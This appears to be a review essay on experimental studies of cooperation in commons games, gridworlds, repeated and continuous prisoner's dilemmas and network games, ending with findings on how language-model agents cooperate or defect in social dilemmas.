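The experiment had 165 participants in 33 groups, and each group played six periods. In three of them, players could send text messages before the harvest, fine one another during it, or do both, depending on the group. In the other three, they could do neither. Some groups played the periods without these options first and others played them last, which made six treatments of five or six groups each. A fine cost the punisher 1 token and the target 2.

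### What talking and fining changed

Groups that started without messages or fines emptied the grid within about 90 seconds, and did so faster in the second and third periods than in the first. *TURFS in the lab* (Janssen and Ostrom, 2008) reported the same rapid depletion in an earlier real-time experiment.

The 2010 paper shows average harvests only as a chart, but its regression gives a good idea of their size. These are the harvests it implies for groups that began with three plain periods, before subtracting tokens lost to fines:

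| | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither messages nor fines (periods 1–3) | 289 | 279 | 269 |
| Then fines only (periods 4–6) | 289 | 276 | 263 |
| Or messages only (periods 4–6) | 407 | 424 | 442 |
| Or both (periods 4–6) | 411 | 416 | 420 |

Messages raised the harvest by about half, although even the best of these figures is only two thirds of what a group could earn. Fines alone didn't raise the harvest, mainly because they didn't make players harvest more slowly. The direct loss from fines was only about 9 tokens per period, since players who couldn't talk imposed about three fines per period and each fine destroyed 3 tokens.

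The benefit of talking also lasted. Groups that exchanged messages in their first three periods earned about as much after the researchers took the messages away. Groups that had both messages and fines did not keep their gains overall, and the drop came in the groups that had used the fines. Janssen and colleagues suggest that punishment erodes agreements. That may be right, but the groups chose whether to use fines. A group whose members broke the agreement would have had more reason to punish, and its agreement might have collapsed anyway.

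Face-to-face conversation also made a very substantial difference in earlier, non-spatial experiments. Janssen and colleagues cite studies from around 1990 in which people chose only how much to take from a common pool. Conversation was free in all these experiments, but Janssen, Tyson and Lee point out in *The effect of constrained communication and limited information* that it is costly in real commons, so the benefit there may differ in size.

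### Why fines worked in the public goods game

The result for fines is more surprising, because punishment had a strong effect in the best-known economic experiments. In 2000, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter added a second stage to the four-player public goods game described earlier. Players saw what each of the others had contributed and could pay to reduce anyone's earnings. Contributions fell over time without the second stage but rose with it, and groups that stayed together ended up contributing nearly everything. In a 2002 version, nobody met the same player twice, so punishers could not benefit later from punishing someone. People punished free riders anyway, and contributions still rose.

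The two kinds of test agree that people will pay to punish. They disagree about whether it makes others cooperate. (Whether punishment leaves a group richer is a separate question. Janssen and colleagues cite several economic games where it cost more than it gained, and one where it paid off once the game had more rounds.)

Janssen and colleagues think the difference arises because a fine is harder to interpret on the grid. In the public goods game, a player can have done only one thing wrong. On the grid, a fine might mean that you took too much, moved too fast or harvested in the wrong place. Consistent with this explanation, people who were fined slowed down if their group had been able to talk, but without communication they behaved no differently from anyone else.

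Fear of retaliation may also have discouraged punishment. In the survey afterwards, players who couldn't talk called it an important reason for not punishing. Players who were fined retaliated 13% of the time in these groups, compared with 9% in groups that could talk. Fehr and Gächter's players didn't learn who had punished them. This difference isn't spatial, and economic games that let players punish back have also had low levels of punishment and cooperation.

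Timing is another possible cause. Fehr and Gächter's players had a separate stage for punishment, in which they could see everyone's contribution, and they received new tokens in the next round. On the grid, a player had to notice the overharvesting, stop collecting and impose the fine before the tokens ran out. If the tokens last 90 seconds, a fine after a minute comes too late. Fines on the grid were also weaker than in the 2002 experiment, where a punisher could take away three units for each one spent.

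Fines may fail to slow the harvest because players can't tell what they are being fined for. An experimenter could test this by letting players attach a reason to each fine, such as "too fast" or "wrong area". If fines then slowed the harvest, the map would matter mainly because it gives people more ways to misbehave, and a matrix game with several kinds of offence should show the same effect.

### Where and when people harvested

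The map is most clearly useful for showing the rules that groups made for themselves. Janssen read the messages from his 2013 study, which had 115 students in 23 groups. Most groups discussed leaving isolated tokens alone so that the resource could recover. They divided the grid into the four corners and the middle, and gave each of the five players one part. Some agreed to wait at the start while the tokens spread, and most agreed to go "crazy" in roughly the last 30 seconds and collect whatever was left.

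These rules come close to the best plan, and they govern where and when people take the resource rather than how much they take. A game in which players choose a number of tokens could have shown that people who talk take less, but not that they do so by dividing the territory or waiting. A repeated game with a growing resource could include the waiting and the final rush, so only the division of the grid strictly needs a map.

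In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues, 2008), participants could pay to replace open access with private property, and half of them did.

The grid also gives a better measure of restraint than the number of tokens a player collects. Janssen counted how many neighbouring tokens each token had when someone took it. People who could talk chose tokens with more neighbours, which does less harm to regrowth. A slow or clumsy player would also collect few tokens, but would have no particular reason to choose them this carefully. The measure can mislead when the grid is nearly empty, because only isolated tokens are left to take.

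### Harvesting out of sight

Janssen used the 2013 study to vary one of the differences between gridworlds and economic games, the amount that players can see. Some groups saw the whole grid and everyone's running total. Others saw only what lay within six cells of their own figure. His regression implies these harvests for groups that began without messages:

| | Whole grid visible | Six cells visible |
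|---|---|---|
| No messages, first period | 293 | 306 |
| No messages, third period | 281 | 246 |
| Messages, first period | 411 | 416 |
| Messages, third period | 515 | 456 |

Limited vision seems to help a little at first, but the evidence is weak. A direct comparison of first-period earnings gave a p-value of 0.08, and the general effect of limited vision in the regression was not significant. Janssen suggests that most people are conditional cooperators, and with a limited view they take longer to notice that someone isn't cooperating.

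The later differences are larger. Groups that could talk gained about 52 tokens with each additional period when they could see everything, but only 20 when their vision was limited. Both sets of groups made the same kinds of agreement, but people with limited vision kept to them less well. A few groups dealt with this by gathering in the middle of the screen at the start, where everyone could check that the others were waiting.

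People also took more isolated tokens when nobody was close enough to see them, especially in periods with messages. This looks like cheating on the agreement, but the researchers didn't choose when a player was out of sight. A player may leave the group because they already intend to cheat, or may end up in a barer part of the grid. A cleaner test would hide players at random moments and tell them when they were hidden.

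### Clean Up with and without identities

The Clean Up experiment varied whether players could identify one another. Hughes and colleagues (2025) recruited 120 people, mostly in their early twenties, from a university participant pool in London and sorted them into 24 groups of five. Each group played seven episodes of about two minutes with identifiable players and seven with anonymous players, and half the groups played the anonymous episodes first.

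In the identifiable condition, every player's figure had its own colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each person had cleaned recently. In the anonymous condition, all the other figures were lavender and players saw only their own bar. The researchers also trained 120 learning agents for each condition and sorted them into groups of five. These are the averages per episode:

| | People, anonymous | People, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable |
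|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning, whole group | 337 | 396 | 299 | 422 |
| Points earned, whole group | 982 | 1,227 | 339 | 604 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Territoriality score | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

People cleaned 18% more when others could identify them, and their groups earned 25% more. At half a penny per point, the extra earnings came to about 25 pence per person per episode. The paper describes anonymity as destroying human cooperation, which is too strong, because anonymous groups still did 85% as much cleaning as identifiable ones.

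The levels for people and agents aren't comparable, because people played longer episodes with faster-growing apples and a river that could get dirtier before growth stopped. The comparison between conditions is sounder, since each human group played both. Group earnings didn't change significantly between the first and last episodes of either condition, whereas contributions fall in ordinary repeated public goods games. But with only 12 groups in each order, the experiment could easily have missed a modest decline.

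The identifiable condition changed two things. Colours let players recognise one another, and bars showed who had been cleaning, even when that person was out of view. Of the participants, 94% said they had looked at the five-bar display, compared with 33% for the single bar. People also reported more concern about what others thought of their cleaning (4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.8). A version with colours but no bars would test whether people can keep track of reputations by watching one another, as they would have to in most real places.

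How the information is revealed may also matter. *Advancing the understanding of behavior in social-ecological systems* (Janssen, Lindahl and Murphy, 2015) describes a public goods experiment by Kreitmair in which people cooperated more when they could choose to reveal what they had done than when the experimenter revealed it automatically, as the bars did in Clean Up.

Fines complicate the result further. Players could fine one another in both conditions, but the identifiable condition made it much easier to pick out someone who hadn't cleaned, and the bars made it clearer what a fine was for. Some people may have cleaned to avoid losing 40 points rather than to look generous. Removing fines from both conditions would separate these motives.

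### Did people take turns?

Hughes and colleagues report that groups solved the problem by taking turns in the river rather than dividing it into territories. A one-shot game can't produce this kind of finding.

They listed the order in which players entered the river. Each entry received a value that depended on how many other turns had passed since the same player's last one: 1 if none had, then 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and 0 after four or more. The turn-taking score is 1 minus the average of these values. It works out as follows:

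| Who enters the river | Score |
|---|---|
| The same player every time | 0 |
| Two players alternating | 0.25 |
| Three players in rotation | 0.5 |
| Five players in random order | About 0.59 |
| Five players in rotation | 1 |

The figure for random order assumes that each entry is equally likely to be any of the five players. The chance that *g* other turns have passed since that player's last one is then 0.2 × 0.8^*g*, which gives

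$$1 - (0.2 + 0.16\times 0.75 + 0.128\times 0.5 + 0.1024\times 0.25) \approx 0.59$$

The human groups scored 0.58 and 0.62, so on average the order in which people cleaned was close to random. The difference between conditions was statistically significant, but it might only mean that people shared the cleaning more evenly when they were identifiable. The identifiable agents scored 0.75, which is much closer to a real rota. Some human groups also came much closer, including one that scored 0.78.

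The territoriality score has a similar problem. For these groups, it reduces to 1 divided by the average number of players who visited each river cell, excluding cells nobody visited. A score of 0.42 means about 2.4 visitors per cell, and 0.36 means about 2.8. If a group goes to the river more often, more of its members will cross the same cells, and the score will fall even if nobody has become less territorial. Identifiable groups did more cleaning, so extra trips to the river probably caused at least some of the fall in their score.

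Groups with higher turn-taking scores earned more, and the researchers estimate that turn-taking accounts for 71 of the 245 points people gained from being identifiable. But they didn't assign groups to take turns, so the link may have another cause. For example, groups in which all five members clean will tend to have both a higher turn-taking score and a cleaner river. Shuffling each group's list of entries many times and comparing the real score with the shuffled ones would show whether the order itself mattered.

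In the harvesting grid, by contrast, most groups agreed to divide up the space. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover in Clean Up. A player in the orchard who sees a cleaner return can expect the apples to thin out soon, and so learns when to go and clean. Players who explore the whole river are unlikely to stumble on a system of fixed patches.

Who benefits from a territory may matter just as much. On the harvesting grid, someone who leaves tokens in their own corner collects the new ones that grow there, as long as the others stay out. In Clean Up, a clean stretch of river helps the whole orchard grow, so looking after your own stretch doesn't protect you from free riders. The harvesting groups could also talk, and it is much easier to agree on corners in words than by moving about. Giving Clean Up players a chat window would show how much of the contrast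 comes from being able to talk.

### An agent model of reputation

The learning agents in the table had an extra term in their reward. Each agent kept a running score of how much every player had cleaned. Each step of cleaning added 1 to the score, which then faded by 3% per step, so half of the credit was gone after about 23 steps. If $c_{\text{self}}$ is the agent's own score and $\bar c$ is the group average, the extra reward is

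$$r_i = -\alpha\max(\bar c - c_{\text{self}},\,0) - \beta\max(c_{\text{self}} - \bar c,\,0)$$

with α between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20. This is the inequity-aversion formula from earlier with cleaning in place of earnings. An agent loses about 15 times as much for each unit it falls below the average as for each unit it rises above it.

The formula never rewards cleaning itself. If nobody cleans, everybody is at the average and nobody is penalized. Once a few agents happen to clean, the others have a reason to keep up. Hughes and colleagues call this a motivation for reputation and connect it to competitive altruism, the idea that people try to look more generous than their peers. But an agent that cleans more than its peers also pays a small penalty, so the formula fits a wish not to fall behind at least as well as a wish to stand out.

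The agents' extra reward depended on who had cleaned, and the researchers represented anonymity by adding a lot of noise to that information. It isn't surprising that agents in the anonymous condition cleaned less, so the match with people on this point is weak evidence for the model. The agents' turn-taking score rose by 0.19 and people's by only 0.04, so the model got the direction right but greatly overestimated the size. A closer match on turn-taking would have been better evidence, because the formula has no term for turns.

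The claims for the model have become more cautious. In 2021, McKee and colleagues wrote that it accurately predicted the spatial and temporal patterns of human behaviour. The 2025 paper says that other models might fit the same facts, and that reputation may not underlie human cooperation in Clean Up. It also notes as a limitation that the agents all know from the start that cleaning is what counts, so the model can't explain how a group comes to see cleaning as the thing to praise.

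Hughes and colleagues argue that earlier agent models, including inequity aversion, wouldn't predict any effect of anonymity because these models don't depend on players' identities. They didn't test this experimentally. Agents that dislike inequality need information about the other players' earnings, and noise in that information might reduce their cooperation too. Training several kinds of agent with the same noise would be a fairer comparison.

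### Reputation without a map

Manfred Milinski, Dirk Semmann and Hans-Jürgen Krambeck showed in 2002 that reputation can sustain contributions to a public good in a non-spatial game. Their participants alternated between a public goods game and a game in which each could give money to another player, knowing how that player had behaved before. Someone who contributed nothing to the public good risked receiving no money later. Contributions stayed high while the games alternated, and fell quickly towards zero once people expected no more rounds of the giving game.

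People also contributed more in Clean Up when others could hold their record against them. The loss from removing reputation was far smaller, though, perhaps because even a selfish player has some reason to clean, as the Schelling diagram suggested. The anonymity was also incomplete, since players could follow a nearby lavender figure for a while and respond to what it did.

The simpler experiment gives better evidence of why reputation works. Milinski and his co-authors made a good reputation worth money and then removed that value, which showed that people were responding to the prospect of later help. In Clean Up, a good reputation might bring fewer fines, more cleaning from others, or just the comfort of not having the shortest bar. Researchers could run the same test in the gridworld by adding a round of the helping game after each episode and telling only some groups to expect it.

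## Which difference changes cooperation: repetition, timing, neighbours or the activity itself?

A gridworld differs from a one-shot game in several ways, including the prospect of meeting again. Experimenters can add some of these differences to a payoff table one at a time, without a map. In such experiments, meeting the same partner again and being able to reply quickly both raise cooperation a great deal. Fixed neighbours have increased cooperation among people much less than expected from simulations. At a fishing pond in the Netherlands, cooperation disappeared when it meant catching fewer fish.

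### Meeting the same partner again

Suppose two people play a prisoner's dilemma, and after each round there is a probability δ that they play another. Your partner uses permanent retaliation, which means cooperating until you defect and then defecting for good. If you always cooperate, you get R in every round. If you defect from the start, you get T once and P in every later round. The expected totals are

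$$\text{cooperate: } \frac{R}{1-\delta} \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging shows that cooperating is at least as good when

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

With the payoffs used throughout (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1), the threshold is one third. At that value, players can expect 1.5 rounds together. A cooperator earns an average of 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 points. A defector also averages 4.5, with 4 points from the first round and 0.5 from later rounds.

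The sucker payoff S doesn't appear in the condition, because you never receive it from a partner who starts by cooperating. Real players can't be sure how their partner will play. If you think your partner uses permanent retaliation with probability *p* and otherwise always defects, then with S = 0 you should cooperate only if *p* is at least (1 − δ)/(2δ). This threshold is 50% when δ is one half, and about 6% when δ is 0.9.

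Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 people making over 157,000 choices. Each person played a series of games, usually with a new partner each time, and each game went on for a random number of rounds. The review estimates first-round cooperation for a set of payoffs that is equivalent, after rescaling, to the one used here:

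| Chance of another round | Average number of rounds | Confidence in partner needed | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 1.1 | Cooperating never pays | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 9.5 | 6% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

A much longer expected relationship raises cooperation by 13 percentage points in the first game and by 61 in the fifteenth. The earliest experiments of this kind, around 1980, gave each person only one game per condition and found small effects, which led researchers to doubt that repetition mattered much.

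People seem to learn partly from the partners they meet. Someone whose last partner began by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to begin the next game by cooperating, even though the next partner was usually somebody else. Players in the human Clean Up experiment never started again with new partners, so they were comparable to people still in their first game. Their results may therefore understate the effect of repetition on experienced players.

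A δ high enough to sustain cooperation in theory doesn't guarantee it. In the seventh game, 49% of people cooperated in the first round when δ was high enough, compared with 14% when it was too low. Cooperation rates were high only where players needed little confidence in their partner.

Repetition also seems to change which motives matter. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite an experiment in which people's gifts in the dictator game predicted their cooperation in repeated games only when cooperation could not be an equilibrium. When asked for their reasons, most players said they wanted to earn the most points in the long run. If the same holds in Clean Up, a player who cleans regularly may be acting more from foresight than from generosity, and a dictator game would not predict well who cleans.

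The uncertain ending also matters. If everybody knows which round is the last, a selfish player will defect in it. Cooperating in the second-to-last round then has no future benefit, so a selfish player defects in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* included games with a fixed number of rounds as a control. People cooperated more when the ending was random, even though the expected length was the same. Gridworld episodes usually last a fixed number of steps, so on this evidence we might expect cooperation in them to break down.

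### Replying quickly

Cooperation may not unravel if players can react fast enough. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds, with the time remaining shown on screen, and then matched them with new partners. The experiment had three versions. In the one-shot version, a single pair of choices determined the payoff for the whole minute. In the second, the minute had eight subperiods, and players saw each other's choice only at the end of each one. In the continuous version, players could switch whenever they liked, saw each other's switches almost at once, and earned points at a rate that depended on their current choices.

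Mutual cooperation always paid 10 and the sucker payoff was always 0, but the other two payoffs varied. The table gives the share of the minute that the median pair spent in mutual cooperation, after 12 periods of practice:

| Temptation (T) | Punishment (P) | One-shot | Eight subperiods | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 0% | 75% | 93.1% |
| 18 | 4 | 0% | 50% | 89.0% |
| 14 | 8 | 0% | 0% | 90.5% |
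| 18 | 8 | 0% | 0% | 81.1% |

The explanation is that a quick reply leaves a defector little time to profit. Suppose *L* seconds remain, your partner takes τ seconds to respond to a defection, and you both then defect until the end. You gain T − R per second while your partner is still cooperating and lose R − P per second afterwards. Defecting now, rather than cooperating to the end, therefore pays only if

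$$(T-R)\,\tau > (R-P)(L-\tau), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad L < \tau\cdot\frac{T-P}{R-P}$$

For T = 18 and P = 4, the fraction is 14/6, or about 2.3. The median player replied to a defection in 0.62 seconds, so defecting was profitable only in about the last 1.4 seconds. With eight subperiods, a reply takes at least 7.5 seconds, and defecting is profitable in the last two subperiods. In the one-shot version, no reply is possible, so defecting is always profitable.

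Quick replies also reduce what a player loses by starting to cooperate. A player who switches to cooperation while the other is defecting gives up P for about a second, and can switch back if the other keeps defecting. The median pair was cooperating fully within five seconds and continued until a few seconds before the end. When a player defected before the last ten seconds, they went back to cooperating of their own accord in 82% of cases.

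This doesn't fully answer the unravelling argument. If your partner plans to defect with 1.4 seconds left, you would do better to defect just before that, and your partner would do better to defect before you. But Friedman and Oprea point out that little is at stake. A player who cooperates until the other defects earns at most (T + P − R)τ less than they would with the best possible plan, where τ is now the reply time as a fraction of the whole period. For the same payoffs, and at 5 cents a point, that limit is about 0.12 points (less than a cent) in continuous time and 1.5 points (7.5 cents) with eight subperiods.

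If players ignore losses this small, cooperation can last. With some further assumptions about when people stop cooperating, Friedman and Oprea derive the median share of time in mutual cooperation:

$$1 - \sqrt{2}\;\frac{T-S}{R-P}\;\tau$$

For T = 18 and P = 4, the formula gives 96% in continuous time and 47% with eight subperiods, compared with 89% and 50% in the experiment. Friedman and Oprea then ran new sessions with between 2 and 60 subperiods. Cooperation never became established with 2 or 4 subperiods. It rose as the subperiods became shorter, and with 60 it came close to the continuous level. Friedman and Oprea acknowledge that other equilibria would give other predictions, but the formula deserves more trust for holding up in new sessions than if it had only been fitted to old data.

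The payoffs affected cooperation a great deal with eight subperiods and very little in continuous time, so the effects of features such as payoffs and timing don't simply add up. An experimenter who found that a higher punishment payoff destroys cooperation in an eight-round game couldn't assume that it would do so in a faster one.

Each pair always had one minute together, so shorter subperiods also meant more of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people need fast replies or just many chances to reply before the end. According to the theory, only the ratio of subperiod length to total time matters, so 60 rounds spread over an hour should sustain cooperation as well as 60 rounds in a minute.

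Hertz and colleagues emphasised that matrix games leave out timing, but a game can include timing without a map. Friedman and Oprea's continuous game has an ordinary payoff table, and its players can watch each other and adjust as they go. A map may even slow replies. If a Clean Up player stops cleaning in protest, the free rider notices no loss until the river gets dirty, and by then everyone else is losing apples too. A fine is faster, but only if the free rider is within range. A gridworld with 1,000 steps may therefore give its players fewer effective chances to reply than a one-minute game with two buttons.

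### Playing with fixed neighbours

Another feature of space is that people deal mainly with those near them, and network games isolate this feature. Interest in these games goes back to a simulation that Martin Nowak and Robert May published in 1992. As *The Future of Social Experimenting* (Helbing and Yu, 2010) explains, players in the simulation sit on a grid and play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, and each then copies the choice of whichever neighbour did better. Cooperators survive by forming clusters.

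In a small example, each player has four neighbours, and the payoffs are 7 for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. A straight edge separates a block of cooperators from the defectors.

| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator inside the block | 4 | 28 |
| Cooperator on the edge | 3 | 21 |
| Defector on the edge | 1 | 10 |
| Defector further away | 0 | 0 |

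The defector on the edge sees a cooperator earning 21 and copies it, so the block grows. If partners were random, both types would meet the same share of cooperators, and defectors would always do better because they get 10 from each cooperator instead of 7. Clustering helps cooperators because most of the benefits of their cooperation go to other cooperators. But a single defector in the middle of the block earns 40, and its neighbours will copy it.

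These results depend heavily on the rules of the simulation. Friedman and Oprea cite work from 1993 in which cooperation on such a grid disappeared once players moved at different times instead of all together. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) conclude in *Evolutionary game theory*, their review of these models, that details of how players interact and update their strategies can change the outcome qualitatively. So whether fixed neighbours help people cooperate depends on how people decide what to do next.

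In 2010, Arne Traulsen and colleagues put people on a grid and found that having fixed neighbours had no significant effect on cooperation. According to Helbing and Yu, the main reason was that people didn't reliably copy a more successful neighbour. They often changed their choice in ways that looked random, especially early on. Helbing and Yu also thought the experiment, which lasted 25 rounds, might have been too short. In their own simulation, which counted a player's own square among its neighbours, payoffs began to recover only after about 40 rounds.

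Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, which they published in 2012. One group of 625 people played on a lattice where everyone had four neighbours. Another 604 played on an uneven network, where some people had 2 neighbours and others as many as 16. Theorists expected the uneven network to produce more cooperation. The payoffs were those in the example above, and they favour cooperation, because a player loses nothing by cooperating with a defector. As a control, the researchers also had people play with neighbours who changed at random every round. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, who used the experiment as a benchmark for language models, give the average rates of cooperation:

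| | Same neighbours throughout | New neighbours every round |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% | 29.2% |
| Uneven network | 40.5% | 32.2% |

The uneven network had slightly more cooperation, but the gap was almost as large when neighbours changed every round (3.0 points) as when they stayed the same (3.7 points). Clusters can't form when neighbours keep changing, so clustering can't explain most of the gap.

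Keeping the same neighbours made a bigger difference, of about 8 points. This may be an effect of repetition, since only people with lasting neighbours can expect their current choice to influence how those neighbours treat them later. The difference is still small compared with the effects of repetition in pairs. One likely reason is that someone playing in a pair can punish a defector without harming anyone else, whereas a player in this game makes a single choice that applies to all neighbours. Someone with four neighbours who wants to punish one defector also has to defect against the other three, who may then retaliate.

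The way people decide also helps explain why the shape of the network mattered so little. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, 2012) replaced the copying rule in a model with behaviour observed in experiments. Some simulated players always cooperated, some always defected, and the rest were "moody" conditional cooperators, whose choices depended on how many neighbours cooperated and on what they themselves did in the previous round. Cooperation then reached the same level on very different networks as in a population with no structure. In a public goods game with fixed neighbours, *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* likewise found no sign that cooperation spread from one person to the next.

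David Rand and colleagues did find an effect in 2014. In their game, a cooperator pays a cost *c* for each of *k* neighbours, and each neighbour receives a benefit *b*. Fixed neighbours sustained cooperation when *b*/*c* was greater than *k*. Under this condition, the benefit from a single cooperating neighbour covers a cooperator's total cost, *kc*.

It is hard to say whether this rule explains the lattice result, because the payoffs there don't have a single benefit-to-cost ratio. Cooperating with a cooperator costs 3 and gives the other player 7, a ratio of 2.3, which is below the four neighbours each person had. Cooperating with a defector costs nothing and gives the other player 10, so the ratio has no limit. The two experiments may be consistent, but an experiment using Rand's payoffs on Gracia-Lázaro's networks would be a better test than these calculations.

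Neither result applies directly to a gridworld. In Clean Up, all five players share one river and one orchard, so a cleaner can't direct the benefits towards other cleaners nearby. Commons Harvest is closer to a network game when its apples grow in separate rooms, because restraint mostly helps whoever is in the same room. But unlike a player in a fixed position, a defector who has stripped one patch can move on to a patch in another room.

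### Catching fewer fish

In all these experiments, people press a button or pick a number. In *From the lab to the field*, Stoop, Noussair and van Soest (2012) tested whether the activity itself affects cooperation. They recruited groups of recreational fishermen at a privately owned fishing facility and set the payments so that a group earned more when its members caught fewer fish. They modelled the incentives on the public goods game, with an uncaught fish in place of a contributed token.

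The fishermen didn't cooperate at all, whereas people in laboratory public goods games usually contribute something. Stoop and colleagues attribute this difference to the type of activity. The fishermen were uncooperative when cooperating meant putting less effort into fishing. Stoop and colleagues also ran a series of further treatments, which ruled out the possibilities that fishermen are less cooperative than students and that people behave better in a laboratory, where they feel that a researcher is watching.

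This is the most direct evidence here that a payoff table can represent the money correctly and still give the wrong prediction. It doesn't show why, but the simplest explanation is that people go to a pond because they enjoy fishing. Someone who would give up a little money to help the group might not also give up an afternoon's fishing. In that case, the activity matters because it changes the real payoffs, and a table that included the enjoyment would give the right prediction. An experimenter could check by asking fishermen how much they would need to be paid to stop fishing when nobody else benefits.

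Other explanations would be harder to fit into a table. People at a pond may see catching fish as the whole point of being there, much as students responded to the name "Wall Street Game". Restraint is also hard to recognise, because a fisherman who sees a neighbour catch nothing can't easily tell generosity from bad luck. A conditional cooperator therefore has little to respond to.

In a later experiment, reported in *Cooperation in a Dynamic Fishing Game*, Noussair, van Soest and Stoop (2015) added a stock of fish that could run out. They worked out that the group would do best by leaving the fish alone until the last period and then catching as many as possible, while self-interested players should exhaust the stock immediately. The fishermen's behaviour strongly supported the prediction for self-interested players. The best plan for the group is much the same on the harvesting grid, where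 groups that couldn't talk also failed to follow it. However, the students on the grid, who collected tokens with the arrow keys, presumably enjoyed the activity less than the fishermen did.

If the activity itself also affects cooperation in gridworlds, it should matter more in some games than in others. Cooperative players in Commons Harvest spend much of their time standing idle next to ripe apples, which is dull, while those in Clean Up have something to do, because they clean by firing a beam at dirt. People might clean more readily than they wait, even if the two games had identical Schelling diagrams. Researchers could test this by giving players in Commons Harvest something harmless to do while the apples grow back.

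### Partial view, travel and skill

We know much less about the features that most obviously make a gridworld spatial, such as seeing only part of the map, having to travel and having to aim. None of the experiments in this section includes any of these, but some come close enough to suggest what they might do.

The nearest evidence on partial view comes from repeated games in which players don't see exactly what their partner did. In one that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, two players choose how much effort to put into a joint project and learn only whether it succeeded. This is a little like seeing a dirty river without knowing who failed to clean it. Many players began by cooperating, but far fewer pairs were still cooperating in the last round. In another experiment, players saw a blurred signal of each other's choices, and cooperation fell as the blur increased. Two experiments with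 a different kind of error found no such drop.

In all of these games, both players received the same imperfect information. On a map, you may see someone strip a patch while I see nothing, so I can't tell whether your fine is justified. Janssen restricted what people could see on the harvesting grid, and groups that could talk improved more slowly as a result. But his restriction hid distant tokens as well as distant players. A version that showed every token and hid only distant players would reveal whether people cooperate less because they can't monitor one another or because they can't judge the state of the resource.

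Travel might affect cooperation mainly by delaying replies. If so, Friedman and Oprea's formula roughly predicts its effect. With our usual payoffs, the predicted share of time in mutual cooperation is 1 − 2.83τ, where τ is the reply time as a fraction of the game's length. In a two-minute game, that is 72% if a reply takes 12 seconds and 43% if it takes 24. Their theory predicts no cooperation once a reply takes more than 30 seconds. These figures are for two players with a fixed payoff table, so we shouldn't expect them to hold in Clean Up. But they suggest a simple experiment in which players press a button to switch actions and the switch takes effect after a delay. Friedman and Oprea propose studying such lags. If a 12-second delay in the matrix game had the same effect as a 12-second walk on a map with the same payoffs, we could treat travel as a matter of timing.

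Skill is the hardest to study this way. In one of the experiments with imperfect information, the computer reversed each player's choice with a probability of one in eight, and both players saw only the resulting choices. A player who meant to cooperate could therefore appear to defect, like someone who aims at the dirt and misses. Cooperation was about as common as Dal Bó and Fréchette would expect without errors, or more common.

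That is encouraging, but those players knew how often mistakes happened and that everyone made them equally often. In a gridworld, some players are clumsier than others, they improve with practice, and a selfish player can pretend to be clumsy. An experimenter could give a randomly chosen half of the players an hour's training with the cleaning beam and tell the whole group who had received it. If trained players cleaned more than untrained players when alone but not in a group, lack of skill could no longer explain why they left the cleaning to others.

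## How do language-model agents behave in each kind of test?

A language-model agent can read the rules before its first move, so it doesn't have to learn by trial and error that apples stop growing when the river is dirty. When researchers tell recent models to maximise their own points, the models nearly always defect in one-shot dilemmas and cooperate much more in repeated games. In gridworlds, most teams of models do less for the group as they gain experience of one another. But how much a model cooperates depends heavily on its instructions, and a model that does badly on a map may be unable to navigate it.

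### Prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 and other models play repeated two-player games. GPT-4 did well in prisoner's dilemmas, where a player can succeed by looking after its own interests, but it kept defecting after its partner defected once. It did worse in a game where two players prefer different meeting places and do best by taking turns, the kind of coordination that Clean Up rewards.

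David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied public goods games in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025). Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, often became free riders, while some ordinary models kept contributing heavily. This raised the worry that models become less cooperative as they get better at reasoning.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that defection isn't limited to reasoning models. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the lower bidder gains at the other's expense. Every model had instructions to maximise its own points. In the one-shot versions, all the newer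 models defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but it free-rode in about 80% of its public goods games.

The researchers then added arrangements that can make it in a player's interest to cooperate. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models with higher payoffs become more common.

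| Arrangement | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None (one-shot game) | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner for many rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, who can see your record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| New partners, who can also see your past partners' records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| A mediator who can play for you | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

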